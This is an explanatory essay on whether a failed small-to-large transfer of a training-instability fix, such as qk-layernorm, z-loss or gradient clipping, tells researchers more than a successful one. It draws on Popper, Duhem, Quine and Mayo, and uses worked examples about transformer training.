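# Why a failed small-to-large intervention transfer can say more than a successful one

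## What a small-to-large transfer test is

Researchers who want to know why a large neural network behaves in some way often study a small one instead. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means gradually adjusting them until the outputs fit the training data. The language models behind today's chatbots can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Training one is so expensive that nobody can afford to repeat the run twenty times, changing one setting each time, to find out why something went wrong. Researchers can afford those repeated runs with a network of ten million parameters.

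To find where training breaks down, a researcher might plot a model's final error against one setting. Each point on the plot requires a complete training run, so testing seven values of that setting at six model sizes, with and without a fix, takes 84 runs for a single figure.

The work usually goes like this:

1. Someone observes an unwanted behaviour in a large model.
2. Researchers reproduce the behaviour in a small model, often by exaggerating a condition that brings it on.
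3. They propose a mechanism, something in the network or its training that produces the behaviour.
4. From the mechanism they derive a change that ought to remove the behaviour, and they check that it does so in the small model.
5. They try the same change on the large model.

An *intervention* is any deliberate change to a network, its data or its training, made to see what follows. A *fix* is an intervention meant to remove an unwanted behaviour. An *explanation* is a claim about which mechanism causes a behaviour. In a *transfer test*, researchers try an intervention from a small model on a large one to test the explanation behind it. The transfer succeeds if the intervention has its predicted effect there, and fails if it does not.

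### What the result is evidence about

A transfer test settles the engineering question of whether a fix works on the large model, at least for that model and those settings. It provides only evidence on the scientific question of whether the explanation for the fix is right, because a fix can work for a reason nobody had in mind. People who train models for a living mostly need the engineering answer, and they can use a fix for years without learning whether the explanation is right.

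The explanation also contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The *small-model claim* is that the mechanism causes the behaviour in the small model. The *same-cause claim* is that the same mechanism causes the behaviour in the large model. Small-model experiments are easy to repeat, so the small-model claim can be very secure while the same-cause claim remains untested. A transfer test provides direct evidence about the same-cause claim. If the fix fails at scale, that casts doubt on the inference from the small model to the large one, but the small-model results remain valid.

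A *rival explanation* to the same-cause claim is a different mechanism that could also produce the behaviour. Predicting the result of a transfer test from any explanation also requires *auxiliary assumptions*, which are the other conditions that must hold for the predicted result to follow, such as correct code or adequate tuning of the large model.

### An example: training that falls apart

Teams training large transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, reported that the loss (the measure of prediction error) sometimes stopped falling and began to rise, even though the same settings had worked for smaller models. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out to study this problem without a large model. They examined two known forms of slow divergence, rather than the sudden spikes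 in loss that often recover.

The first form arises in attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw on other tokens. For every token the network computes two lists of numbers, a query $q$ and a key $k$. The score of token $i$ for token $j$, its attention logit, is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\langle q_i, k_j \rangle}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the lists. A function called softmax then turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one. If queries and keys grow during training, the scores grow with them, until nearly all the weight lands on a single token. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, ran into this while enlarging an image model: at around 8 billion parameters the loss diverged after a few thousand steps, and they traced the failure to extremely large attention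 logits. Their remedy, which they credit to work by Gilmer and colleagues, was to apply layer normalization to the queries and keys before multiplying them. Layer normalization brings a list of numbers to a standard scale. The remedy goes by the name *qk-layernorm*, or QK-Norm in more recent papers, which often use a simpler normalization.

Output-logit divergence, the other form, arises at the network's output, where the model gives every entry $i$ in its vocabulary a score $y_i$. The entry's probability is $p_i = e^{y_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{y_j}$ over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves every probability unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not determine their overall level. Late in training the scores can drift to very negative values, and the run diverges. *Z-loss* corrects this by adding a penalty of $10^{-4} \cdot \log^2 Z$, which pulls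 $\log Z$ back towards zero. It goes back at least to the Mesh TensorFlow library and to PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, according to *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026).

Wortsman and colleagues produced both forms of instability in small language models, one with as few as 2.4 million parameters, by raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Without qk-layernorm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. This pattern makes the small models useful, because a small model trained at a high learning rate seems to fail in the same way as a large one trained at an ordinary rate.

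To put a number on this they defined *learning-rate sensitivity*. They trained each model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and computed

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta \in [a,b]}\big[\min(\ell(\mathcal{A}(\eta)),\, \ell_0) - \ell^*\big].$$

Here $\ell(\mathcal{A}(\eta))$ is the final loss after training at rate $\eta$, $\ell^*$ is the best loss at any rate in the range, and $\ell_0$ is the loss before training, which caps the penalty for a run that diverges. The measure is the average increase in final loss from a badly chosen learning rate. A low value is good, but the paper points out that a network that does no better than chance at every rate also scores zero, the best possible value, so the measure can only be interpreted alongside the curves of loss against learning rate.

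With qk-layernorm and z-loss, models trained successfully across the full three orders of magnitude of learning rate, including a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a rate of 0.3. Up to some critical rate, the curves with and without each fix were indistinguishable, which suggests that the fixes act on the instability and otherwise have little effect on the loss. Sensitivity to learning rate still rose with model size, even with qk-layernorm. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) later reported that the effect of QK-Norm also depended on the learning rate in a 360-million-parameter model. At a rate of 0.001, the final loss was 2.496 with QK-Norm and 6.334 without it, while at the lowest rate the model without it did slightly better.

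Wortsman and colleagues suggest that attention logits blow up because they grow faster than most quantities in the network. Most quantities grow in proportion to the magnitude of the parameters, but an attention logit is a product of two such quantities, so doubling that magnitude roughly quadruples the logit. They also tested two other explanations. The first was that queries and keys were pointing more and more in the same direction, which would raise their product even if neither grew, but measurements showed that their magnitude had grown instead. The second was that the softmax caused the instability, but it still occurred when they replaced the softmax with a different function.

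### Which way the study ran

Most of this study ran the five steps in reverse. Engineers already used qk-layernorm and z-loss on large models, and Wortsman and colleagues then tried them on small ones. This was a sensible way to find out whether the small models were worth studying, and they did show the same problems and respond to the same fixes. But it was not a transfer test, because the large-model result was known before the small-model work began.

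Two parts of the study did go from small models to large ones. In one, Wortsman and colleagues tracked the largest attention logit early in training, across model sizes and learning rates, and noticed that every run in which it exceeded 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the trend and predicted that the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters, would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01 without qk-layernorm. When they trained that model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

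This was a forecast of a behaviour, not a trial of a fix, but it does support the claim that size and learning rate cause damage through the same mechanism. If the mechanisms were separate, there would be no particular reason for one threshold to mark the breakdown in both cases. In another experiment that supports the claim, the researchers forced the attention logits in a 10-million-parameter network up to chosen values. Learning deteriorated at around 1,000, and by 10,000 the network did worse than a version with all its attention and processing layers removed. Still, the forecast rests on one run, and a model with 4.8 billion parameters is much smaller than the largest models.

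The other part concerns $\epsilon$, a setting in the training algorithm AdamW. AdamW divides each update by a running measure of gradient size plus $\epsilon$, a tiny constant that is normally $10^{-8}$. (The gradient is the signal that tells training which way to move each parameter.) Gradients shrank as models grew and as learning rates rose. At the largest scale they were approaching $\epsilon$, where the constant starts to dominate the divisor and updates become too small. The researchers lowered $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ in a 4.8-billion-parameter model, and the loss improved. Raising it to $10^{-6}$ made the loss diverge. This is the closest the study comes to a transfer test, but the researchers had not first shown that the fix works in a small model, where the problem barely appears.

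In the conference version, which has the same title, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude that small models can be used to reproduce instabilities reported at scale, predict instabilities before they emerge, and reveal new ones. They do not conclude that a fix found in a small model will work in a large one.

### The same fixes in 2025 and 2026

Both fixes are now common. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open language model OLMo 2, cites Wortsman and colleagues among its reasons for adding z-loss. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that OLMo 2's successor kept z-loss at a tenth of the strength and used QK-Norm alongside it, at both 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a newer use of z-loss, applying it to the outputs of expert sub-networks inside the model.

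Both fixes have been challenged. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes QK-Norm as common in modern models but argues that it discards useful information in the lengths of queries and keys. In the paper's comparison at 7 billion parameters, a model without QK-Norm finished with nearly the same validation loss as one with it (2.89 against 2.90), so QK-Norm may add little to a large run that is stable without it. According to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026), the large language model Kimi K2 limits attention logits by clipping, which shrinks the relevant weights whenever a logit passes a set limit. In 400-million-parameter models, *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports lower loss with normalization than with clipping throughout training. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*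 (2026) reuses the learning-rate sensitivity measure and finds that models with z-loss still diverge occasionally at high learning rates, where some alternatives remain stable.

All this use is good evidence on the engineering question but much weaker evidence on the scientific one. *PLaMo-100B* (2024), a report on a Japanese language model, cites Wortsman and colleagues for its use of z-loss but, unusually, acknowledges that it remains uncertain whether z-loss stabilises training as intended. The developers kept it because it did no visible harm and because the z-loss value tended to jump when a run had a bug.

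QK-Norm has also failed in new settings, in one case because an auxiliary assumption was false. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes training with Olmo 3's version of QK-Norm and a different training algorithm, Muon, and finding that attention logits kept growing. Attention runs in several parallel units, or heads, and Olmo 3's version normalizes all the heads in a layer together, which let the logits in a few heads grow unchecked. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth. The false assumption was that restraining a whole layer restrains every head in it. The failure doesn't count against the idea that oversized logits cause the instability, but someone who saw only the first attempt could easily have blamed that explanation.

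People disagree about whether we learn more about an explanation from a failed transfer test than from a successful one. Falsificationists say we do, because a failure can refute an explanation but a success can never prove one. Objectors reply that a failure has too many possible causes to refute anything in particular. On the probabilistic view there is no general answer, because what we learn from either result depends on how likely that result was beforehand under the explanation and under its rivals.

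## The case that a failure says more than a success

Suppose a team believes that a certain mechanism makes the training of its large model unstable, and has a fix that removes the instability in a small model. The team tries the fix on the large model and it fails. A falsificationist would reason like this:

1. If the explanation is right, the fix works on the large model.
2. The fix did not work.
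3. So the explanation is wrong.

If the fix succeeds, it is tempting to argue in the other direction:

1. If the explanation is right, the fix works on the large model.
2. The fix worked.
3. So the explanation is right.

*Confirmation and Refutation of Theories*, an introduction to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, sets out the general forms of both arguments. Concluding from a failed prediction that the explanation (here, the same-cause claim) is false is *modus tollens*, which is valid: if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Concluding from a successful prediction that it is true is the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*, because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false.

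Suppose someone claims, wrongly, that a shortage of aspirin in the body causes headaches. A tablet should then help, and it often does. But aspirin works by reducing the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that make nerves more sensitive to pain, so it can ease a headache whether the cause was a fever or a hangover. If a full dose did nothing, that would be strong evidence against the shortage theory, because making up a shortage should remove its effects.

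### The logical argument

The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of science on this difference in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his main book on scientific method. Scientific laws are general, so they cover cases that nobody has observed. However many white swans we have seen, it does not follow that all swans are white. Popper argues that no further principle can justify the step from observed cases to a general law. Such a principle would itself be a general claim, so experience could support it only with the help of a higher principle, and so on without end. He thinks calling the law "probably" true does not help, because the step from past cases to a probability would need a principle of its own. But ordinary deduction is enough to show that a single black swan contradicts the law.

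Successes at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters do not prove that a fix prevents some instability in every large transformer, because it could still fail at 400 billion. One genuine failure at any of those sizes refutes the claim. The explanation behind the fix is even harder to prove, because it could be wrong even if the fix worked on every large transformer. Aspirin could likewise cure every headache without any headache being caused by a lack of aspirin.

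This asymmetry holds only for general claims. A single success proves that a fix works on *at least one* large model, but no number of failures can refute that claim, because the fix might still work on the next model. An engineer who wants to know whether a fix can ever work at scale therefore learns more from a success. Explanations, however, do imply general claims. If oversized attention logits cause the instability, then keeping the logits small should prevent it wherever it occurs.

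The logical argument is sound, but it shows only that a failure can refute an explanation and that a success cannot prove one. We can still learn a great deal from a success, because evidence can be informative without being proof, as nearly all scientific evidence is. The argument also assumes its first premise, and the French physicist Pierre Duhem objected that such a premise is true only if many auxiliary assumptions are true as well.

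### The numerical argument

When people say that a failure teaches more than a success, they often mean that it rules out more explanations. When a fix works, most of the rival explanations usually predicted that it would, so the success rules out few of them. When it fails, the result counts against all of those explanations. This argument is easy to confuse with the logical one because both favour failures, but it depends on a factual assumption about what the rival explanations predict.

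In a made-up example, a large model's training keeps diverging. The team suspects that a few faulty documents in the training data, such as long runs of garbled text, produce enormous gradients that change the parameters too much. The team trains a small model on data with garbled documents added and finds that *gradient clipping* prevents the divergence. Clipping scales any gradient longer than some limit down to that limit. The team then tries clipping on the large model.

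To see what the rival explanations predict, it helps to look at what clipping does to a training step. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the parameters $\theta$ by the gradient $g$ times the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g.$$

With a limit of $c$ on the length of the gradient, this is the same as training with an effective learning rate of

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right),$$

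where $\lVert g \rVert$ is the length of the gradient. If the limit is 1 and the gradient has length 10, the step is a tenth as long as it would have been. The team chose the limit to catch rare bad documents. But if nearly every gradient in the large model is longer than 1, clipping shortens nearly every step. As a side effect, the team has lowered the learning rate for the whole run, and a lower learning rate can prevent many kinds of divergence.

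(The side effect depends on the training algorithm. With AdamW, clipping would do less to shorten the steps, because the algorithm's own division by gradient size largely cancels a constant rescaling.)

Suppose there are five explanations, exactly one of which is right:

- *Faulty documents.* Garbled text produces huge gradients. Clipping limits the damage from each one, so it should work.
- *Growing attention logits.* Queries and keys grow until attention breaks down. With shorter steps they grow more slowly, so clipping should work.
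- *Overshooting.* Each step jumps past the low point it was heading for and lands higher up on the other side, where the gradient is steeper and the next jump is longer. Clipping stops the jumps from growing, so it should work.
- *A runaway layer.* The layer that turns tokens into numbers changes faster than the rest of the network can adapt. Clipping slows that layer down with everything else, so it should work.
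- *Rounding.* The computer stores parameters with too few digits and rounds small changes away, so some parts of the network stop learning while others carry on. Shorter steps would lose even more changes to rounding, so clipping should fail.

Measured by the number of explanations ruled out, a failure is four times as informative as a success. If clipping works, the team can rule out only rounding, and it has no more reason than before to prefer faulty documents to the other three remaining explanations. If clipping fails, the team can rule out all four explanations that predicted success, including its own, which leaves only rounding.

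Now suppose the team considers the same five explanations but tries a different fix, removing the garbled documents from the training data and changing nothing else. Only the faulty-documents explanation predicts that this will work, because under the other four the cause of the divergence is still there.

| Explanation | Clipping the gradient | Removing the garbled documents |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty documents | works | works |
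| Growing attention logits | works | fails |
| Overshooting | works | fails |
| A runaway layer | works | fails |
| Rounding | fails | fails |
| **Crossed out by a success** | **1** | **4** |
| **Crossed out by a failure** | **4** | **1** |

If removing the documents works, the team can rule out four explanations, leaving only its own. If it doesn't work, the team rules out only its own explanation and still has to choose between the other four. The team now learns more from a success than from a failure, although the model, the instability and the list of explanations are the same as before.

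The change does not affect the logical argument. A failure still refutes the faulty-documents explanation by modus tollens, but a success still does not prove it, because nothing in the experiment guarantees that the team's list of explanations is complete. For example, removing documents also changes the order in which the model sees the remaining ones, and the run may have diverged because of an unlucky order.

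A success that rules out rival explanations does so by modus tollens. In the clipping test, if rounding had caused the divergence, clipping would have failed. Clipping did not fail, so rounding was not the cause. The result that counts as a success for the team's explanation is therefore a failed prediction for the rounding explanation. A falsificationist who thinks that we learn only by refuting things can accept that we learn a lot from some successes, because one success can refute several rivals at once.

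Most transfer tests may still resemble the clipping test. Researchers try a fix on a large model because it has already worked on a small one, and fixes that act on many causes at once are more likely to pass that first stage. Lowering the learning rate is one such fix, and so is anything that lowers it as a side effect. But some fixes are narrower. If qk-layernorm worked mainly by shortening every step, it should have changed the loss even at learning rates where models were stable without it, and Wortsman and colleagues found that it did not.

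Counting the explanations each result rules out is a flawed measure because it treats all five as equally believable. If the engineers had been nearly certain that rounding was to blame, a success with clipping would have been very informative even though it ruled out only one explanation. To say exactly when a failure is more informative, we need to know how probable each explanation was before the test and how probable each result would be if that explanation were true.

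### Popper on when a success counts

Popper thought successes had some value. His lecture *Science* (1957) describes how, as a student in Vienna in 1919, he noticed a difference between Einstein's theory of gravitation and the psychology of Alfred Adler, which explained people's behaviour by their feelings of inferiority. Popper worked with Adler for a time and once told him about a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this new case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

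Popper complained that no behaviour could have counted against Adler's theory. Adler could say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who risks his life to save the child both feel inferior. The first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Each case showed only that someone could describe it in Adler's terms, though it looked like a confirmation.

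Einstein's theory implied that the sun's gravity would bend starlight, so that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly farther from it. The sun's glare usually hides those stars, but astronomers can photograph them during an eclipse and again at night, then compare the distances between the stars in the two photographs. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. Popper was impressed by how risky the prediction was, because the absence of a shift would have shown that the theory was wrong, and everybody before Einstein would have expected no shift.

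Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a *risky* prediction, meaning that someone who did not know the theory would have expected a result that contradicted it. When a theory passes such a test, he calls it *corroborated*.

To judge how risky a transfer test is, we can ask what an experienced engineer who had never heard of the explanation would have expected. In the made-up example, the engineer would probably have expected clipping to help, because shorter steps help with many kinds of divergence, so its success does little to corroborate the faulty-documents explanation. The same engineer would not have expected removing a tiny fraction of the training data to help much. If that stops the divergence, the explanation has passed a risky test, and Popper would count that in its favor.

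A prediction can also be risky because it is exact. Popper admits in a footnote that he simplified the eclipse story, since older physics could account for about half of the shift if light behaved like a stream of projectiles. Eddington therefore had to measure the size of the shift to tell the two theories apart, because the older one could also have predicted some shift. Wortsman and colleagues' forecast that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would diverge was risky in this way because they also predicted the size of its largest attention logit. Predicting only divergence would have been much safer, since many things can make a model diverge.

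This qualifies the idea that failures teach more than successes. Popper's favourite example of good science is a successful prediction, and by his standard it taught physicists a great deal. He later argued that science needs some successes to make sense of its failures. If every new theory failed its first test, he thought, scientists would have no idea which parts of their theories were wrong.

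Popper thought we should ask which tests a hypothesis has withstood, and that it was a mistake to look for its probability. When he called a theory corroborated, he did not mean that the evidence had made it probable. The philosopher John D. Norton takes him at his word and reads "corroborated" as meaning simply that a theory has survived severe testing.

That is awkward for anyone who has to act on the result, such as a team deciding whether to rely on an explanation for its next, larger model. On a strict reading of Popper, the team has no reason to think the explanation will hold there just because it passed a hard test before. In *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2006) makes a related complaint about Popper's followers, who hold that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. She argues that they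 have never shown why anyone should accept this principle. Mayo defines a *severe test* as one that the claim would very probably have failed if it were false. This gives a reason to care about severity, because passing such a test is hard to attribute to luck. But it requires judging how probable a pass would have been if the claim were false, and the clipping test is weak by that standard, since clipping would probably have worked even if the documents were harmless.

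### Popper on when a failure counts

Popper was also more careful about failures than his reputation suggests. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he accepts that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because someone can always say that the experiment was unreliable or that the conflict between the result and the theory is only apparent. Modus tollens is valid, but scientists must accept that the prediction failed before they can use it to reject the theory.

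He therefore counted a theory as falsified only if scientists discovered a *reproducible* effect that contradicted it. In practice, they have to state a modest hypothesis describing the effect, and that hypothesis has to pass tests too. For the clipping test, the hypothesis might be that large models of this design diverge at this learning rate even with clipping. The team could test it by repeating the run with different random starting values, or by training models of two or three other sizes.

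Transfer tests often fall short of this standard. Large runs are so expensive that a failed transfer may rest on a single run that nobody will repeat. By Popper's rule, one diverging run does not falsify the explanation, but it does give the team a reason to look for a reproducible effect, which may cost less to find at an intermediate size.

Popper also held that people trying to rescue an explanation after a failure may add an auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole set of claims easier to test. He approved of Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which says that no two electrons in an atom can share the same state. He disapproved of George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's suggestion that moving objects shrink in their direction of travel. In his view, their suggestion only restored agreement with an experiment that had contradicted the old theory, and led to no new prediction that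 could fail.

The same rule separates good and bad responses to a failed fix. When QK-Norm failed, NCP-ArchPreview could have said that its model was unusual. Instead it blamed the way the model grouped the attention heads, an explanation it could test by normalizing each head separately. The logits stopped growing. If they had kept growing, the paper would have had to give up that explanation, and the idea that normalization can restrain the logits would have been in more doubt than before.

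## The case that a failure cannot say which assumption was wrong

The falsificationist argument assumes that if the explanation is right, the fix works on the large model. But even when the explanation is right, the fix can fail because an engineer mistyped it or because the learning rate is so high that the run would collapse anyway. What people actually believe is that the fix works if the explanation is right, the code is correct, the settings are suitable, and so on. When the fix fails, at least one of those conditions is false, and the failed run alone doesn't show which.

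### Duhem's argument

Pierre Duhem made this argument about physics in *Physical Theory and Experiment* in the early twentieth century. He thought testing was simpler in physiology. A physiologist who believes that the front roots of a spinal nerve carry movement and the back roots carry sensation can cut a front root and see whether the part of the body the nerve serves stops moving but still feels. While he looks, he can put his theory out of his mind. A physicist can't do that, because he needs theory to read his instruments.

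One of Duhem's examples is Otto Wiener's experiment on polarized light, which vibrates in one direction only. Physicists disagreed about the direction, and Franz Neumann held that it was parallel to what they called the plane of polarization. Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, a beam hitting a glass plate at 45° should combine with its own reflection to form light and dark bands. He found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

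But to predict the bands from Neumann's claim, Wiener also had to assume that the brightness of light at a point depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration there, and that a photographic plate records brightness accurately. Henri Poincaré showed that if brightness depends on potential energy instead, Neumann's claim is consistent with the experiment.

The same reasoning applies to a transfer test. Let $S$ be the same-cause claim, $A_1$ to $A_n$ the auxiliary assumptions, and $W$ the statement that the fix works on the large model. Then

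$$(S \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \rightarrow W, \qquad \neg W, \qquad \text{so} \quad \neg S \vee \neg A_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg A_n.$$

If all the assumptions together imply that the fix works, and it doesn't, then at least one of them is false. This is still valid modus tollens, but it refutes only the list as a whole. If the team goes on to blame $S$, it assumes that everything else on the list is true. Duhem pointed out that such a refutation is only as secure as the scientist's confidence in the other assumptions.

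Some claims can be tested with very few extra assumptions. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, gives the example of Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could refute it by plotting enough positions of one planet. To derive a planet's orbit from Newton's laws, however, they also have to assume, for example, that only gravity acts on the planets. A transfer test is much more like Newton's case, because many other assumptions must hold for the explanation to predict the final loss.

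Duhem thought a physicist looking for a fault was in the position of a doctor rather than a watchmaker. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one by one, but a doctor can't dissect a patient to reach a diagnosis and has to work from symptoms that affect the whole body. People who train neural networks can work like the watchmaker on a small model, where they can change one part at a time, but have to work like the doctor on a large one.

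### The stronger thesis

In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. His version is much more radical, though the two are easy to confuse. He held that we can keep any statement "come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs. Suppose we believe there are brick houses on Elm Street, but we go there and see none. We could give up the belief, or we could decide that we are on the wrong street or hallucinating.

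Philosophers often call this the Quine-Duhem or Duhem-Quine thesis. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) describes its strong form, which holds that the problem of dividing the blame has no solution. If that were true, a team could never have a good reason to blame a failed transfer on its explanation or on anything else.

Duhem did not believe this. He thought logic leaves the choice open and scientists make it with what he called *good sense*. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory of light by adding one auxiliary assumption after another. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and when Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly, Biot stopped defending it. He could have changed another assumption without contradicting himself, but Duhem thought this would have shown a lack of good sense. Gillies accepts this but thinks good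 sense is more a problem for further study than a solution. He adds that Duhem, an outstanding logician, rejected both atomism and Einstein's relativity.

Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, argues against the strong thesis. He grants that people can cling to a theory whatever happens, but he considers this a fact about human psychology. To establish anything about science, Quine would have to show that clinging to the theory is always *reasonable*, and Laudan argues that he never did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* replies on Quine's behalf that our standards of reasonableness are themselves beliefs we could revise, so Laudan can't take them for granted.

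That reply is little use to a team with a failed run, though it may matter to a general theory of knowledge. The team disagrees about whether the learning rate was too high, which it can check by ordinary means, and nobody wants to revise the standards of evidence. There are also general proposals for dividing blame among assumptions. Gershman describes one that uses the probability of each assumption before the test, though Deborah Mayo disputes that approach. So the strong thesis is a poor guide to transfer tests. Duhem's weaker claim, that a failure doesn't by itself identify the false assumption, is much harder to dismiss.

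### Seven things a failed transfer can mean

Suppose a large model's training tends to break down, with the loss jumping at some point and never fully recovering. A team suspects that attention logits in a few heads grow until attention stops working, so it adds a penalty that rises with the size of the logits. The breakdowns almost disappear in a small model. The team then trains the large model once with the penalty, and the final loss is no better than before.

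The example is made up, and so are these seven accounts of what went wrong:

1. *The large model has a different problem.* Its attention logits were never large. Rounding errors in the stored parameters built up until the loss jumped.
2. *It has the same problem and a second one.* The penalty kept the attention logits small, but the scores at the model's output were drifting too, and a few thousand steps later they caused a breakdown of their own.
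3. *The fix was too weak at the new size.* The penalty is an average over all the attention heads. The small model has 16 heads and the large one has 4,096, so a single runaway head counts for 256 times less, and the penalty barely restrains it.
4. *Someone implemented the fix differently.* To save memory, the large model's code never stores the full table of attention logits. An engineer therefore calculated the penalty from one token in a hundred, and missed the few tokens whose logits were running away.
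5. *Nobody retuned the hyperparameters.* These are settings, such as the learning rate, that people choose before training. The large run kept its old learning rate, which was too high once the penalty added its own gradient to each step.
6. *A side effect hid the benefit.* The breakdown did not happen. But some heads need large logits to pick out a single token, for instance when copying a name from earlier in the text, and the penalty made them worse at it. This raised the loss by about as much as the extra stability had lowered it.
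7. *The team made too few large runs.* The penalty cut the chance of a breakdown in the large model from 80% to 40%. A hundred runs would have made that obvious. The team had one run, and it was unlucky.

In the last case, the fix had at least part of the effect the team predicted, but nobody could see it. The table shows how each account affects the two claims in the explanation. "Survives" means only that the failure gives no reason to reject the claim.

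| What went wrong | Small-model claim | Same-cause claim |
|---|---|---|
| Different cause | survives | false |
| Same cause plus a second | survives | survives, but is incomplete |
| Fix too weak | survives | survives |
| Different implementation | usually survives | survives |
| Hyperparameters not retuned | usually survives | survives |
| Side effect | survives | survives |
| Too few runs | survives | survives |

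The same-cause claim is false in only one row. Some rows may be far more likely than others, so this doesn't mean the claim has a one-in-seven chance of being false. But the other six rows correspond to six auxiliary assumptions, and it is hard to be sure of all of them at once. Suppose each has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest. Then the chance that all six hold is $0.9^6$, or about 53%. If one false assumption is enough to spoil the result, a correct same-cause claim will fail its test almost half the time.

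The second row is awkward for a different reason. The team was right that growing logits cause breakdowns in the large model, but its prediction also needed the unwritten assumption that nothing else does. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, argues that every theory comes with a hidden *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clause, which makes it even harder to decide what a failed prediction has refuted. This assumption often fails for large models, because a bigger network can have problems that never arise in a small one.

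The small-model claim holds up much better. To predict what the penalty will do in the large model, the team needs a premise about what causes breakdowns in that model. The small-model experiments gave the team a reason to believe that premise, but their findings are not a premise of the prediction, so its failure does not refute them by modus tollens. If a plumber stops a leak in one house by replacing a washer, and the same repair fails next door, the failure gives him no reason to think that the first washer was sound.

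Two rows include the word "usually" because the team may find a fault in its earlier work while looking for the cause of the failure. It might compare the two versions of the code and discover that the small-model version also halved the learning rate whenever the penalty was switched on. The lower rate alone could have prevented the breakdowns. Or it might notice that it had tried ten learning rates with the penalty and only one without it, so that it mistook the effect of better tuning for an effect of the penalty. In both cases the small-model claim loses its support, but the evidence against it comes from the small-model work, and the failed run only gave the team a reason to look.

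### Rescuing an explanation

A falsificationist could accept all this and still be worried. If six excuses are always available, nobody ever has to give up an explanation.

Popper meant to prevent this with his rule that a rescue must make the whole set of claims easier to test. A rescue that breaks the rule is *ad hoc*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, his standard example was Marxism. He thought it had once made real predictions that capitalism would destroy itself and that revolution would come first in the most developed economies. When neither happened, its defenders could blame counter-revolutionaries without identifying what the counter-revolutionaries had done or what we should now expect to see.

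"The hyperparameters must have been wrong" is ad hoc in the same way if the team says nothing more specific. "The learning rate was too high" is better because it implies that a run at a lower rate will succeed. "The penalty was 256 times too weak" is better still because it specifies what to change and by how much. All six excuses can be made testable like this, but testing them may take another large run. If nobody can afford that run, the excuse protects the explanation just as well as an untestable one would, and Popper's rule doesn't exclude it because it is still testable in principle.

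The rule also can't tell a team whether a testable rescue is correct. Astronomers found this out when they used the same rescue twice.

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, the planet did not quite follow the orbit that astronomers calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the auxiliary assumption that there were only seven planets. Each calculated where an eighth would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846 astronomers found Neptune less than a degree from the position Le Verrier had predicted.

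Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's theory. The point where it comes closest to the sun was moving round slightly faster than predicted, by about 41 seconds of arc per century (less than an eightieth of a degree) according to Simon Newcomb's 1898 estimate. Le Verrier tried the solution that had worked before and proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and according to Gershman, Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but there was no such planet. In 1915 Einstein replaced Newton's theory with general relativity, which explained about 43 seconds of arc per century, within Newcomb's margin of error, without an extra planet.

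The two problems looked very similar at first, as Gillies observes, but the auxiliary assumption was wrong in one and the main theory was wrong in the other. Vulcan was a good rescue by Popper's rule, because astronomers could use the hypothesis to predict where to point their telescopes. If anything, Le Verrier had better reason to believe in Vulcan than in Neptune, since the method had already worked once.

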